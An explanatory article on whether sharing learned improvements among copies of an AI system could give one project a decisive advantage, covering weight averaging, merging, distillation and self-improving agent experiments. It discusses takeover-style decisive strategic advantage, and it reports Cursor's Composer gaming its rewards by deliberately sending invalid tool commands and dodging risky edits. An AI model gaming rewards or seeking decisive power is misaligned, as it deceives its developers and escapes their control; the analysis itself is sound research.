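# Would sharing what it learns across its own copies give an AI system a decisive advantage in self-improvement?

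## What internal sharing is and what would make it decisive

Internal sharing means passing learned improvements among the copies of an AI system run by a single project, such as a company, a university laboratory or a state programme. People share what they learn more slowly. A surgeon needs years to bring a trainee up to her own level, and much of what she knows is lost when she retires. A project can duplicate an improved AI system as a computer file and start a thousand copies on the same day. If those copies work on AI research, each improvement may help them find the next, and some people expect this to put one project far ahead of all the others.

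Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this question in a debate that began on a blog in 2008 and ended on stage in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchange. Hanson saw a chance of under 1% that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%. Much of their disagreement was about whether improvements stay with whoever makes them or spread to others. Hanson argued that a system working alone would need a huge advantage of some other kind to make up for the improvements everyone else shares.

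### Weights and copies

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a long series of arithmetic steps. The numbers that determine what this arithmetic does are called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. To set the weights, a training program gives the network an example or a task, measures how far the output falls short, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Everything the model has learned by the end, from grammar to chemistry to programming, is stored in the weights, but it is spread across so many of them that nobody can read off the chemistry by looking at them.

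A copy is one running instance of the model. Copies of one model start with the same weights, so they begin equally able, but they diverge as soon as they get different work. For example, one copy may be asked to find a fault in a program. It reads files, tries repairs and keeps the results in its context, the text that the network takes in at each step, including instructions, documents and its own earlier output. The context may come to hold something valuable, such as the fact that the fault appears only when two processes write to the same file. But the weights usually don't change during the task, so when the task ends and the context is discarded, the next copy starts from where this one started.

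Anything in the weights reaches every new copy when the file is duplicated, but a finding in one copy's context reaches the others only if something carries it across, such as a note that they read or further training that works the finding into the weights. Researchers use the term continual learning for learning that happens while a model is in use and lasts beyond a single task. Without any continual learning, a project could run a million copies for a year and they would be no better at their work at the end, however much each of them had found out.

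In 2008, Yudkowsky had a different kind of machine in mind, a program that understands its own source code and rewrites it. A neural network has no such readable code, so its self-improvement, meaning its work on making itself or its successor more capable, looks more like ordinary research. Copies of the current model write software, run experiments and help design the next model's training.

### What there is to share

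A learned improvement is anything one copy acquires that makes later work better. The simplest kind is a fact. For example, a copy that discovers that a batch of training data contains the answers to the test used to grade the model could tell the others in one sentence. Tools and code are almost as easy to share. If one copy writes a program that cuts a routine check from an hour to ten minutes, the others can run it without knowing how it works.

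Skills are harder to share than facts. Suppose that a copy, after extra training on failed experiments, can tell from the first hour of a training run that the run will go wrong, but no list of rules captures how. The project then has to give the other copies the changed weights or put them through the same training. A better training method does not help the copies already at work. If a new order of presenting examples brings a model to the same ability with a fifth less computing, the benefit arrives with the next model, perhaps months later, and every copy of that model has it from the start. So no single figure can describe how fast copies share what they learn, because a fact may reach the whole project in minutes while a better training method has to wait for a training run.

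Yudkowsky first described internal sharing as an exception to his argument that AIs of different designs would find it very hard to trade what they had learned. He argued that each would store its knowledge in a form that made no sense inside the others, so improvements would tend to stay with the system that made them. He allowed that copies might avoid this difficulty if their makers designed them to trade within their own "code-clade", a family of AIs that run on the same code.

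External sharing is the flow of improvements between projects. It happens through publication, trade, imitation, staff moves and leaks, and some of it is only half-intended. Hanson gave the example of a software company that sets up in Silicon Valley knowing that departing employees will take its secrets with them, and accepts this because new employees will bring secrets from other companies. The same improvement can spread both internally and externally. A thousand copies of a system may be using a new tool within hours, while a rival project may take months to get it.

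### Productivity, speed and lead

Copies of an AI system can learn from one another very quickly, but that alone doesn't show that one project will get far ahead of all the others. Writers often treat three separate questions as one: whether sharing makes the copies more productive, whether it makes self-improvement fast, and whether it puts one project far ahead of the rest.

Productivity means how much useful work a project's copies do when they share what they learn, compared with the same copies when they don't. The speed of self-improvement depends on productivity, but also on other factors, such as the supply of chips, how long experiments take, and whether new ideas become harder to find. A project's lead is measured against other projects, so a gain that every project gets doesn't increase it. Growth is local when one project pulls far ahead of all others, and global when the whole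 field speeds up together.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Three laboratories, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each run a thousand copies on research into better models. In every hundred hours, each copy loses forty to problems that another copy in the same laboratory has already solved. Ash then sets up a shared notebook where copies record their solutions and look for existing ones before starting a job. The loss falls to ten hours, so useful hours rise from sixty to ninety, making each copy 50% more productive.

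The 50% rise in productivity makes Ash's models improve 50% faster if the copies' labour was what limited the research. But every promising idea may need a large trial run, and Ash still has chips for only twenty of those a month. The extra labour would then go into choosing the trials more carefully, which might speed up improvement by only 10%.

In the case that favours Ash, the pace does rise by half. If all three laboratories set up notebooks in the same week, the whole field speeds up and Ash gains on nobody. If Birch was six months behind before, it can now reach Ash's present position in four, so Ash's lead has shrunk in calendar time, even though its models are still better than Birch's by as much as before. If instead the three start level and Birch and Cedar take a year to think of the notebook, Ash does what would once have been eighteen months' work in that year and ends it six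 months ahead. The notebook is equally good in both cases, but the rivals take longer to copy it in the second. A lead can also grow when progress is slow. If Birch and Cedar lost their supply of chips and stood still, Ash would pull ahead even if its own progress was very slow.

Hanson made the same distinction in 2011 with an example about brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains. If emulations ran twenty times faster than people, but no team could run them more cheaply than any other, the economy would be more productive and grow faster without any group gaining a local advantage. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of part of a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists hardware advantages of digital minds, including components ten million times faster than neurons and signals that travel about two million times faster. These speeds affect how quickly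 AI might improve, but Hanson argued that they don't affect who gets ahead, because every competing team has silicon.

Yudkowsky accepted the distinction. He wanted to separate the question of whether some vastly better design is possible from the question of whether one group would get it first, and he complained that Hanson slid from doubting that such a gap could be crossed to claiming that the world would cross it together. The complaint is partly fair, because speed and lead affect each other. Hanson agreed that local growth becomes more likely if one process speeds up while everything around it keeps its old pace. Suppose a rival relies on leaks and gets each improvement six months late. At the old pace, it is six months of progress behind. If the leader's pace rises by half and leaks take just as long, the rival is behind by what would have been nine months of progress at the old pace.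 The leader's advantage therefore depends a great deal on whether internal sharing is faster than external sharing, and by how much.

### When a lead is decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be nearly enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the holder may have to be safe from attack both now and later. An AI system could therefore do catastrophic harm without having a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense.

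An AI project has a decisive advantage when its rivals can neither catch up with it nor stop it. Rivals here include governments, and rivals may act together, using armies and embargoes as well as research. A laboratory whose models are two years ahead of everyone else's does not have a decisive advantage if the police can quickly shut it down.

Even in ordinary commerce, being faster than competitors is often not enough to beat them. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky cited an analysis by Carl Shulman, another participant in the blog debate, that whoever could run emulations 10% faster than the competition would soon supply the entire market. He then mentioned a contrary study, from the consultancy McKinsey as he recalled, which found that factories differ in productivity by a factor of five and that the less efficient ones still take ten years to go out of business. Hanson replied that products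 and firms compete on many dimensions, so even being twice as good at one thing is seldom a large advantage. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true in real life, and blamed inefficient markets. The factory study is good evidence that less efficient firms can survive a competitor's moderate and fairly stable advantage, but much weaker evidence about an advantage that compounds. A project that doubled its abilities every month while others stood still would pass a factor of five during the third month.

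A system can also gain ability without gaining as much power. *Superintelligence 8*, which summarises another chapter of Bostrom's book, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. The objection is especially strong for self-improvement, because a system can become superb at designing training runs and still depend on people for electricity, chips, money and permission. To make its lead in AI research decisive, it would also have to be good at obtaining those things or doing without them.

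Rivals also have time to react, and how much depends on what they can see. Hanson said that if an AI's rise took two years and became visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is not unheard of. Both remarks seem right, so a rate of self-improvement that could be decisive for a hidden project might not be if rivals could see it.

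Finally, a lead may be decisive only for a while. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on a scenario of rapid AI progress, compares true superintelligence with the first nuclear weapons. A country that gets the bomb a year before its enemy can strike at once and win, or it can wait and end up in a cold war. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, did not strike, and then had a nuclear rival. It is also doubtful that its few early bombs would have been enough against the Soviet Union, which had just survived losing much of its territory and army to Germany. A project with a year's lead in AI would likewise have to know that its lead was large enough, and be willing to act on it, before the year was out.

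## How one copy's learning reaches the others

A project has six main ways to pass what one copy learns to the others. The copies can write notes for one another, or share code and tools. The project can train one model on another's outputs, copy a model's weights, average the changes that training makes in many copies, or merge the weights of copies trained separately. These methods differ greatly in how much they transfer, and even more in what happens when two copies have learned different things.

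### Notes, code and tools

The simplest way for a copy to share what it learns is to write a note in a shared store. When another copy starts a job, software searches the store and puts the notes that seem relevant into that copy's context. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, credits researchers at Meta with introducing it in 2020. Reading the notes doesn't change a copy's weights, so the next copy has to look them up again. The article compares such a system to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself.

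Writing a note takes very little work, but reading notes uses up context. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of a word. If a thousand copies each write a hundred-word note every hour, they produce about 133,000 tokens an hour. The longest context windows that Transformer describes hold about two million tokens, so the notes would fill one in fifteen hours and leave no room for work. The copies therefore have to search the notes and read only some of them, and a copy won't find what it needs if it doesn't know to look for it. For example, a copy that is about to grade a model may never check whether the training data contained the test. A wrong note can also mislead every copy that reads it.

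Code is better for anything that a copy can turn into a procedure. The copy that writes a program puts it in a shared library for the others to run. The main drawbacks are the testing and upkeep, since a fault in a popular tool reaches every copy that uses it. Different improvements also combine well as code. A library can hold a thousand tools, and adding another usually doesn't break the others. Two copies may still make conflicting edits to the same program, but ordinary software shows them which lines conflict, and they can test the combined version. Group-Evolving Agents, an experimental system whose self-improving agents share their experience, relies on text and code of this kind.

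### Training one model on another's outputs

Some skills don't fit into notes or programs, but they show in a model's behavior. In distillation, a project trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to transfer the knowledge of many models to one. Averaging the models' predictions gave better answers, but running them all for large numbers of users could take too much computation. Distillation doesn't require access to the teacher's weights or even its design, so a rival with access to a system's answers can distil it too.

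A finished answer shows the student only the tokens the teacher chose. The teacher can also pass on the probability it gives to every possible next token. If it gives 60% to one token and 25% to another, the student can learn that the second was also a reasonable choice.

A student that trains only on the teacher's answers gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Developers now often use on-policy distillation instead, in which the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for the token to the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the score is about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 10% and the teacher 40%, the score is about +1.4, and training makes it more likely.

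The method also works with several teachers, and developers now use it to combine specialists. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a language model, describes training a general model and seven specialists, each in its own field. The general model then becomes the student. It writes 512 answers at a time, and the software sends each one to the specialist in the relevant field and uses that specialist's scores to adjust the student's weights. Nothing at this stage independently checks whether the answers are right, so the student can pick up the specialists' mistakes along with their skills.

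Combining what many teachers know into one student takes a lot of computing, but the amount doesn't rise in proportion to the number of teachers. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using twelve specialists as teachers, each with 250 billion weights and together far too large to fit on the developers' AI chips. The developers kept one specialist on the chips at a time and swapped in the others from ordinary memory. Because each question goes to only one teacher, scoring a batch of answers takes the same amount of computing with twelve teachers as with two. The student still needs enough practice in every field, though, and somebody has to know which teacher to trust on which question. That is easy when the project has deliberately trained one specialist in web coding and another in medicine. It would be much harder with a thousand copies that had each learned something slightly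 different while working.

A student may fail to learn a skill even from a well-chosen teacher. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports an experiment with specialists in five fields, all built on the same small model. The student matched the finance specialist, which had trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), but struggled with the specialists in medicine and tool use, which had trained on worked examples. New teachers can also damage what the student already knows. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that the developers of Nemotron 3 Ultra guarded against this by using an earlier version of the student as the teacher in areas that no specialist covered.

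### Copying the weights

Copying a model's weights transfers everything it has learned, including skills that nobody can describe. The copy is exact and needs no further training. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits a second can transfer in less than three minutes.

Sometimes the project can send much less data. In low-rank adaptation, developers freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones. Transformer says these extra weights take up about as much storage as a short phone video, but warns that the method suits small updates better than large changes in skill.

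Copying one model's weights over another's erases whatever the second model had learned. Suppose that two copies start from the same weights, and one learns to spot training runs that will fail while the other learns to write faster programs for AI chips. If the project copies the first model's weights over the second's, both models can spot failing runs but neither can write the faster programs. The project could keep both models and send each job to the right one, but neither could do a job that needs both skills alone. Copying therefore spreads a single improvement easily, but separate improvements have to be combined in one set of weights before any copy can have them both.

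### Averaging the updates

If the copies pool their learning in small steps, they can stay identical while they learn from different material. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and an author of the distillation paper, described this in an October 2025 interview that The Singju Post transcribed. A thousand identical copies each look at a different part of the internet and work out how they would like to change their weights. Then all of them make the average change. For a single weight and n copies, with Δ₁ standing for the change that copy 1 proposes, the rule is:

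new weight = old weight + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

If a weight is 0.500 and four copies compute changes of +0.004, +0.002, −0.001 and +0.003, the average is +0.002 and every copy moves to 0.502. The copies then repeat the process with new examples. Developers already train large models this way, with copies of one model on many chips, so the method is known to work for training. Using it to pool what copies learn on the job is much less common.

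In a June 2025 interview, also in The Singju Post, Hinton said this makes digital minds billions of times better than people at sharing information. He said that a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits and that people do well to exchange 10 bits a second, while copies of a network exchange trillions. The University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, the announcement of a talk he gave, has millions instead of billions, so these figures are best read as rough illustrations.

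They also measure data moved, and most of that data isn't knowledge. By Hinton's own estimate, a page of 25 sentences carries about 2,500 bits. If one copy trains on the page, its update may change all of its trillion weights, and at 16 bits a weight the project has to send 16 trillion bits. The update can't contain more about the world than the page did, so sending the page would take over six billion times less data. But the update saves the other copies the work of learning from the page. That saving is small for one page but large for months of practice, which the other copies could not easily repeat.

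A sentence can also be worth much more than its 100 bits because the reader already knows so much. For example, telling a laboratory that "the training data contains the test answers" might save it a month. Hinton's comparison also depends on the copies having the same weights. It compares AI systems with people rather than one AI project with its rivals, which can also average updates among their own copies.

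But each additional copy helps less than the one before. Each copy's proposed change combines a useful part, which all the copies share, with noise from the particular examples it saw. Averaging n proposals divides the variance of the noise (its average squared size) by n. Suppose the variance in a single proposal is 1,000 times the squared size of the useful part. In a standard simple model, one step of the best length then makes n / (n + 1,000) of the progress that a step without noise would make. That is about 1% for ten copies, 50% for a thousand, 91% for ten thousand and 99.9% for a million. Going from ten thousand copies to a million therefore takes a hundred times as much data, but each step makes only about 10% more progress.

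A batch is the set of examples used for one update. The critical batch size, about 1,000 in this example, is the point where adding more examples to a batch starts to help less. Beyond it, extra data is useful mainly if the project can use it for more updates, one after another. The idea goes back to a 2018 paper by Sam McCandlish and colleagues, who estimated the critical size from noise in the gradients.

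Frequent averaging also takes a lot of communication. Copies in distant data centres can reduce it by training separately for many steps before they average. Their weights diverge during those steps, and the more they diverge, the more averaging them resembles merging separately trained models.

### Merging separate changes

In a merge, each copy first trains on its own until it has learned something substantial. The project then takes the difference between each copy's final weights and the weights they all started from, and adds those differences to the starting weights. If Δ₁ is now the whole change that copy 1 has made to a weight, and a₁ is the share of that change the project wants to keep, the rule for k copies is:

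merged weight = base weight + a₁Δ₁ + a₂Δ₂ + … + aₖΔₖ

Merging takes almost no computing because it is only addition. The hard part is choosing what share of each copy's changes to add. The merge adds the changes in full if every share is 1, and averages them if every share is 1/k, where k is the number of copies. The table shows what both choices do to three weights after two copies have trained separately.

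| Weight | Copy A's change | Copy B's change | Full sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.20 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| 3 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.10 |

Weight 1 ends up where it started, so whatever either copy gained by changing it is lost. Only copy A changed weight 2, and averaging halves that change. Both copies made the same change to weight 3, and the full sum moves it twice as far as either copy's training did. With a thousand copies, averaging would leave a thousandth of a change that only one copy had made, while the full sum would make a change shared by all of them a thousand times as large. The next round of training can correct such errors in the step-by-step averaging that Hinton described, but a merge on its own has no next round.

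Researchers call this damage interference. It happens even without direct clashes, because each weight contributes to many abilities at once. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) reports that adding other specialists' changes to a fixed specialist could lower its performance in its own field. The paper proposes adjusting each specialist before the merge so that it keeps its answers in its own field and answers like the original model everywhere else. This improved results on image and language tests, but the project must know beforehand which field each specialist is for.

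Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured how the benefit grows with the number of specialists. They took base models with between half a billion and 72 billion weights and trained nine specialists from each, in fields such as algebra, biology and code. They then merged them in many different combinations, for a total of 10,866 merged models. They scored each by its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On average, the loss with k specialists followed a simple rule:

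loss = floor + A / (k + b)

Here the floor is the lowest loss that merging can reach for a base model of that size, A determines how much merging can reduce the loss, and b is a small correction. If b is close to zero, merging five specialists achieves 80% of the maximum possible improvement over a single specialist, and merging nine achieves 89%. Merging a thousand could add at most the remaining 11%. Wang and colleagues tested no more than nine, so the estimate for a thousand is an extrapolation.

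Their mathematics also explains why the gains run out. Merging specialists in equal shares moves the base weights by the average of their changes. Adding specialists makes that average steadier but shrinks what each one alone contributed. Merging a thousand copies that had learned mostly different lessons would produce a model with the lessons they shared and only faint traces of the rest. Unequal shares might do better, but the proof doesn't cover them.

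In the same experiments, the merged models performed almost as well as a single model that had trained on all the fields together, and larger models merged better than smaller ones. But merging may have worked this well partly because all nine specialists learned from solutions that one model, DeepSeek-R1, had written. They probably had more in common than copies that had spent a month on different jobs.

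Copies that work apart for longer learn more but become harder to merge. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), image-recognition specialists averaged 88.4% accuracy on their own tasks after 256 training steps and 90.0% after 2,048. Yet three common merging methods gave about 3% higher accuracy with the less trained specialists. Language-model specialists improved from 78.2% to 81.9% over the same range, while the merged models lost at least 2.4% with every method.

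Developers of current models disagree about how useful merging is. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a programming model with five specialists, describes a "see-saw effect" in which improving performance in one field worsens it in another, and its developers used distillation instead. *Branch and Consolidate* says merging produces less reliable gains for large language models than for models that have stayed close together, and uses a merge only to give the student a better start. However, *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a comparison in which merging recovered most of the gains. These findings are compatible because a merged model can keep most of the average gain and still do badly in one field.

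Merging the models and then repairing the result with distillation seems the most sensible approach at present. But the reported projects combined five, seven or twelve specialists prepared for the purpose. None of these reports describes combining what hundreds or thousands of copies have learned separately on the job.

### What products learn from use

Merging requires the copies' weights to change as they work, and in most products they don't. One reason is forgetting, in which later training interferes with earlier training. If one round of training raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.80 and the next round, on different material, lowers it to 0.20, the model loses some of the earlier lesson, much as it would in a merge. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the loss is sudden and severe. They first saw it in small networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer mentions some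 evidence that it may be worse in larger language models. Developers reduce it by mixing old examples with the new ones, which makes each update more expensive.

In early 2026, according to Transformer, the weights of frontier models stayed fixed after release. When a chatbot such as Claude seems to remember a user, software has stored information from earlier chats in a separate database and gives it to the model as text. A user's correction may therefore improve the chatbot's later answers to that user, but other users benefit only if the company includes the correction in a later round of training.

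Researchers are trying to change this with new designs. Google's Titans runs a small memory network beside a frozen main model and updates the small network whenever something unexpected happens. Google's Nested Learning work uses some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly, so that new information does less damage to old. HOPE, a model built this way, did better than standard models on several tests, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the tests did not show that it could learn new skills in real use. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that such models probably just forget a little less.

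Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, was more hopeful and predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. But even a full solution would not settle how copies share what they learn. If each copy updated its own weights all day, the copies' weights would diverge, and the project would have to average, merge or distil the copies to combine what they had learned.

At least one company updates the weights of a released product from its use. Cursor makes a code editor with an AI system, Composer, that writes and edits programs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions and turns users' reactions, such as whether they kept an edit, into rewards. It adjusts all the weights, tests the new version for unexpected declines in performance, and releases it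 if the results are good. Every user of that version then benefits from other users' sessions.

Composer 1.5 showed modest gains in a comparison on live users. Its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is so noisy that they need large batches to see any progress.

Cursor also uses this method to train Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next. A new version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Tab probably improves faster because it has one narrow job and users immediately accept or reject each suggestion. A copy that does research might wait weeks to learn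 whether an idea was any good.

Pooling can also spread bad habits. At first, Cursor's training threw out every example in which Composer had sent an invalid command to one of its tools. Invalid commands therefore carried no penalty, and Composer began to send them deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later it avoided risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed both problems and changed the rewards. If they had missed them, each new version would have brought the habits to every user within hours.

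Customer privacy limits how much a company can pool. If the company keeps a law firm's notes in a separate database, they stay with that firm and can be deleted on request. If it trains its shared weights on the notes, they affect the model that every other customer uses, and their influence cannot easily be removed. Customers who forbid training on their data add nothing to the shared weights. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could keep some of the learning inside each one. Privacy is far less of a constraint for a laboratory whose copies work on its own research, because it already owns the code, notes and results.

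### Steinhardt's 2,500 years of learning in a day

In *What will GPT-2030 look like*, published in 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt predicted that copies of one language model in 2030 would be able to do 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning in one day. This is the best-known estimate of what pooled learning could achieve, and Steinhardt credits Hinton with the argument behind it. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, later made a related argument about copies that pool what they learn in different jobs.

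Steinhardt estimated that the computing power needed to train such a model would be enough to run the finished model for 1.8 million years at human speed, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. If the training run takes 1.2 years, the same chips can run 1.8 million / 1.2 = 1.5 million copies at once, which he rounded down to a million. In one day, a million copies gather a million days of experience, or about 2,740 years, which he rounded to 2,500.

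He got the same figure, a million days, from the number of users. In January 2023, ChatGPT had about 13 million users a day, and he guessed that they asked for the equivalent of 50,000 days of text, or five to six minutes each. Twenty times as many users would bring the total to a million days.

Steinhardt assumed that humans think at 380 words a minute, which comes to about 547,000 words in a 24-hour day without sleep. The forecast therefore means that a million copies could process about 550 billion words in a day. That is plausible, but the calculation doesn't depend on what the words are about. The result would still be 2,500 years if all the copies spent the day answering the same question.

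Knowledge can grow much more slowly than experience. Suppose that users' requests contain 100,000 different lessons, all equally common, and that each of a million copies meets one at random during the day. Together the copies would meet nearly all 100,000, so about nine in ten meetings would repeat a lesson that another copy had already met. A tenth as many copies would find about 63,000 lessons. On the second day, the million copies would have almost nothing left to find. Real lessons are not equally common, so a large number of copies would still help to find the rare ones, but averaging also dilutes rare lessons the most.

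Steinhardt considered whether so much experience could be put to use at once. He replied that batches in the millions are already routine and that learning suffers little below the critical batch size. If he meant millions of tokens, the usual unit for language models, batches that size would still require very frequent updates. At his figure of 1.33 tokens a word, a million copies produce over eight million tokens a second. With batches of four million tokens, the project would have to update all the copies twice a second. It could use much larger batches and update less often, but it would eventually pass the critical size, and most of the extra experience would then add little.

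Updating less often has another drawback, because learning builds on earlier learning. A person in the second year of a job uses what they learned in the first. A million copies that pool their lessons once a day cannot build on one another's discoveries until the next morning. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, they could do so four or five times a day.

Cursor's results also give a rough idea of how much improvement such experience can bring. At Steinhardt's rate, a billion tokens is nearly four years of human thought, so each five-hour cycle takes in at least several human-equivalent years of experience. Cursor reports changes of about 2% to 3% in how users respond to Composer's work. Other kinds of work may yield more, because Composer had already been trained extensively and users' reactions are a weaker training signal than a clear test of success. Still, by human standards, 3% seems a small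 improvement for several years of experience.

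## Experiments in which self-improving agents share experience

Several research groups have built AI agents that improve themselves, and a few have tested whether the agents improve more when they share what they learn. An agent in these experiments is a language model plus the program around it, which gives the model instructions, runs its tools and selects the text the model receives at each step. The agents rewrite that program but don't change the model's weights, so they share text and code.

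### Self-improvement in separate branches

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system that the sharing experiments start from. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a practical AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries each change and measures the result.

The system starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. The parent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its program. The new agent then takes a coding test. If it still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Keeping weaker agents helped, because two of the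 best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents.

Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair faults in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Typical improvements were an editing tool that could replace a single line instead of a whole file, and a routine that made several attempts at a task and chose the best. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

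In a second experiment, the original agent wrote every change, so the improved agents never made any themselves. Progress soon tapered off. This suggests that the improvements build on one another, since an agent that is better at coding is also better at rewriting its own code.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents share improvements only through inheritance. A child gets everything in its parent's program, but nothing passes between branches. If one branch develops a better editing tool and another develops a better way to check its work, no agent has both unless one branch also develops the other's improvement independently. Copying one model's weights over another's also fails to combine their improvements.

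### Sharing between branches

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, let agents from different branches learn from each other. Their system also keeps an archive, but each round starts with two parents and produces two children. To choose the parents, it gives every agent in the archive a score:

score = share of tasks solved × √novelty

Novelty depends on which tasks an agent solves. The system first computes a distance between each pair of agents:

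distance = 1 − (tasks both solve) / √(tasks the first solves × tasks the second solves)

If two agents solve 30 tasks each and have 24 in common, the distance is 1 − 24/30 = 0.2. An agent's novelty is its average distance from the four agents most similar to it. An agent that solves 60% of the tasks and has a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.12, while one that solves 50% and has a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.15. The second agent would rank higher, although it solves fewer tasks, because it can do things that others can't.

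The system then pools the changes that built each parent's program, the parent's attempt at a randomly chosen task that it failed, the log of that attempt, and the test result. For each parent, one model reads the whole pool and suggests changes to the agent's tools, instructions or way of working, and another model writes the changes into the program. The system tests each new agent on ten tasks to make sure that it still works. On SWE-bench, the agent then tries 50 more tasks, and the two best agents go on to the full set.

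Weng and colleagues compared this with their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a parent agent has access only to its own history. On SWE-bench, each method produced 60 new agents, two per round for 30 rounds with sharing and one per round for 60 rounds without. Both used the same models on the same schedule, and a full run of either cost about $13,000, nearly all of it for testing. The best agent solved 71.0% of the tasks with sharing and 56.7% without. On Polyglot, where each method produced 40 agents for about $1,500, the best agent scored 88.3% with sharing and 68.3% without.

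The records of the two SWE-bench runs show how sharing could have produced the gain. Weng and colleagues identified nine tools that had driven most of the progress. The best agent with sharing had eight of them, five of which came from different parents. The best agent without sharing had five. Other agents in its archive had invented the remaining four, but in branches that never merged with its own.

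Weng and colleagues also put faults into agents' programs by hand. An agent with a partner whose program had no fault made the repair in 1.4 rounds on average, compared with five for an agent working alone. This was an easy case for sharing, because the partner's history gave the faulty agent a working program as an example.

Sharing may not account for the whole gain on the benchmarks, because the two methods also chose parent agents differently and no further experiment separated the effect of that choice from the effect of the shared pool. The two SWE-bench scores may also come from different sets of tasks. A score of 56.7% is 34 out of 60 tasks, and no whole number of the full set's 500 tasks gives that percentage. No whole number out of 60 gives 71.0%. If the agent without sharing was tested only on the smaller set, some of the 14.3-point gap could reflect a difference in difficulty.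 The Polyglot result is safer in this respect, since 88.3% and 68.3% are 53 and 41 of the same 60 tasks.

### Sharing results instead of histories

An agent that reads another's raw history has to work out which changes helped. In *MetaShare*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) replaced the history with a short record of each change and its measured effect. After every test, a model describes the change in a sentence or two, such as adding a retry when the agent's output has the wrong format. The system stores the description, along with the difference between the new agent's score and its parent's, in a pool of up to 100 records from all branches. A change that raises the score from 40% to 45% is recorded as +0.05, and one that lowers it to 38% as −0.02.

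Before an agent makes its next change, it receives up to five of the most successful changes from other parents, as ideas to adopt, and up to five of the worst, as warnings. Every ten rounds, a model that Bhutani and colleagues call the auditor, which isn't given the agents' task, reads the changes in the pool and lists kinds of change that no branch has tried. Three runs of the agent's model then each propose a change. Simple checks discard proposals that don't work as code, and the system randomly picks one of the rest to test.

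Bhutani and colleagues compared MetaShare with DGM-Hyperagents, a later version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that can also rewrite the part of its program that proposes changes. In five kinds of work, MetaShare's median final score was at least as high, and it needed 1.7 to 2.9 times fewer rounds to find its own best agent, but for three of the five, the DGM-Hyperagents figures came from an earlier paper. The average score also doesn't show that performance fell on some tasks. In a test on financial audits, accuracy at spotting signs of fraud rose from 4% to 57%, but accuracy at judging exposure to losses fell from 69% to 15%.

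Further experiments come closer to isolating the effect of sharing, because they switched off the pool but kept the three proposals per round. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Median accuracy over five runs was 72% without the pool, 78% with the shared records and 83% with the auditor as well. All three figures are probably a little high, because they come from the same data that Bhutani and colleagues used to pick the best agent. The full system found its best agent after 36 rounds, compared with 55 without the pool.

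On Polyglot, the score was 28% without the pool and 45% with the full system, but most of that gain came from a change of model. The auditor suggested choosing between models, and the agents switched from o3-mini to GPT-4o-mini, which did better on these tasks. In runs that stayed with o3-mini, the score was 34% with the full system and 30% without the auditor. The shared records alone added two points, the auditor four, and the new model eleven.

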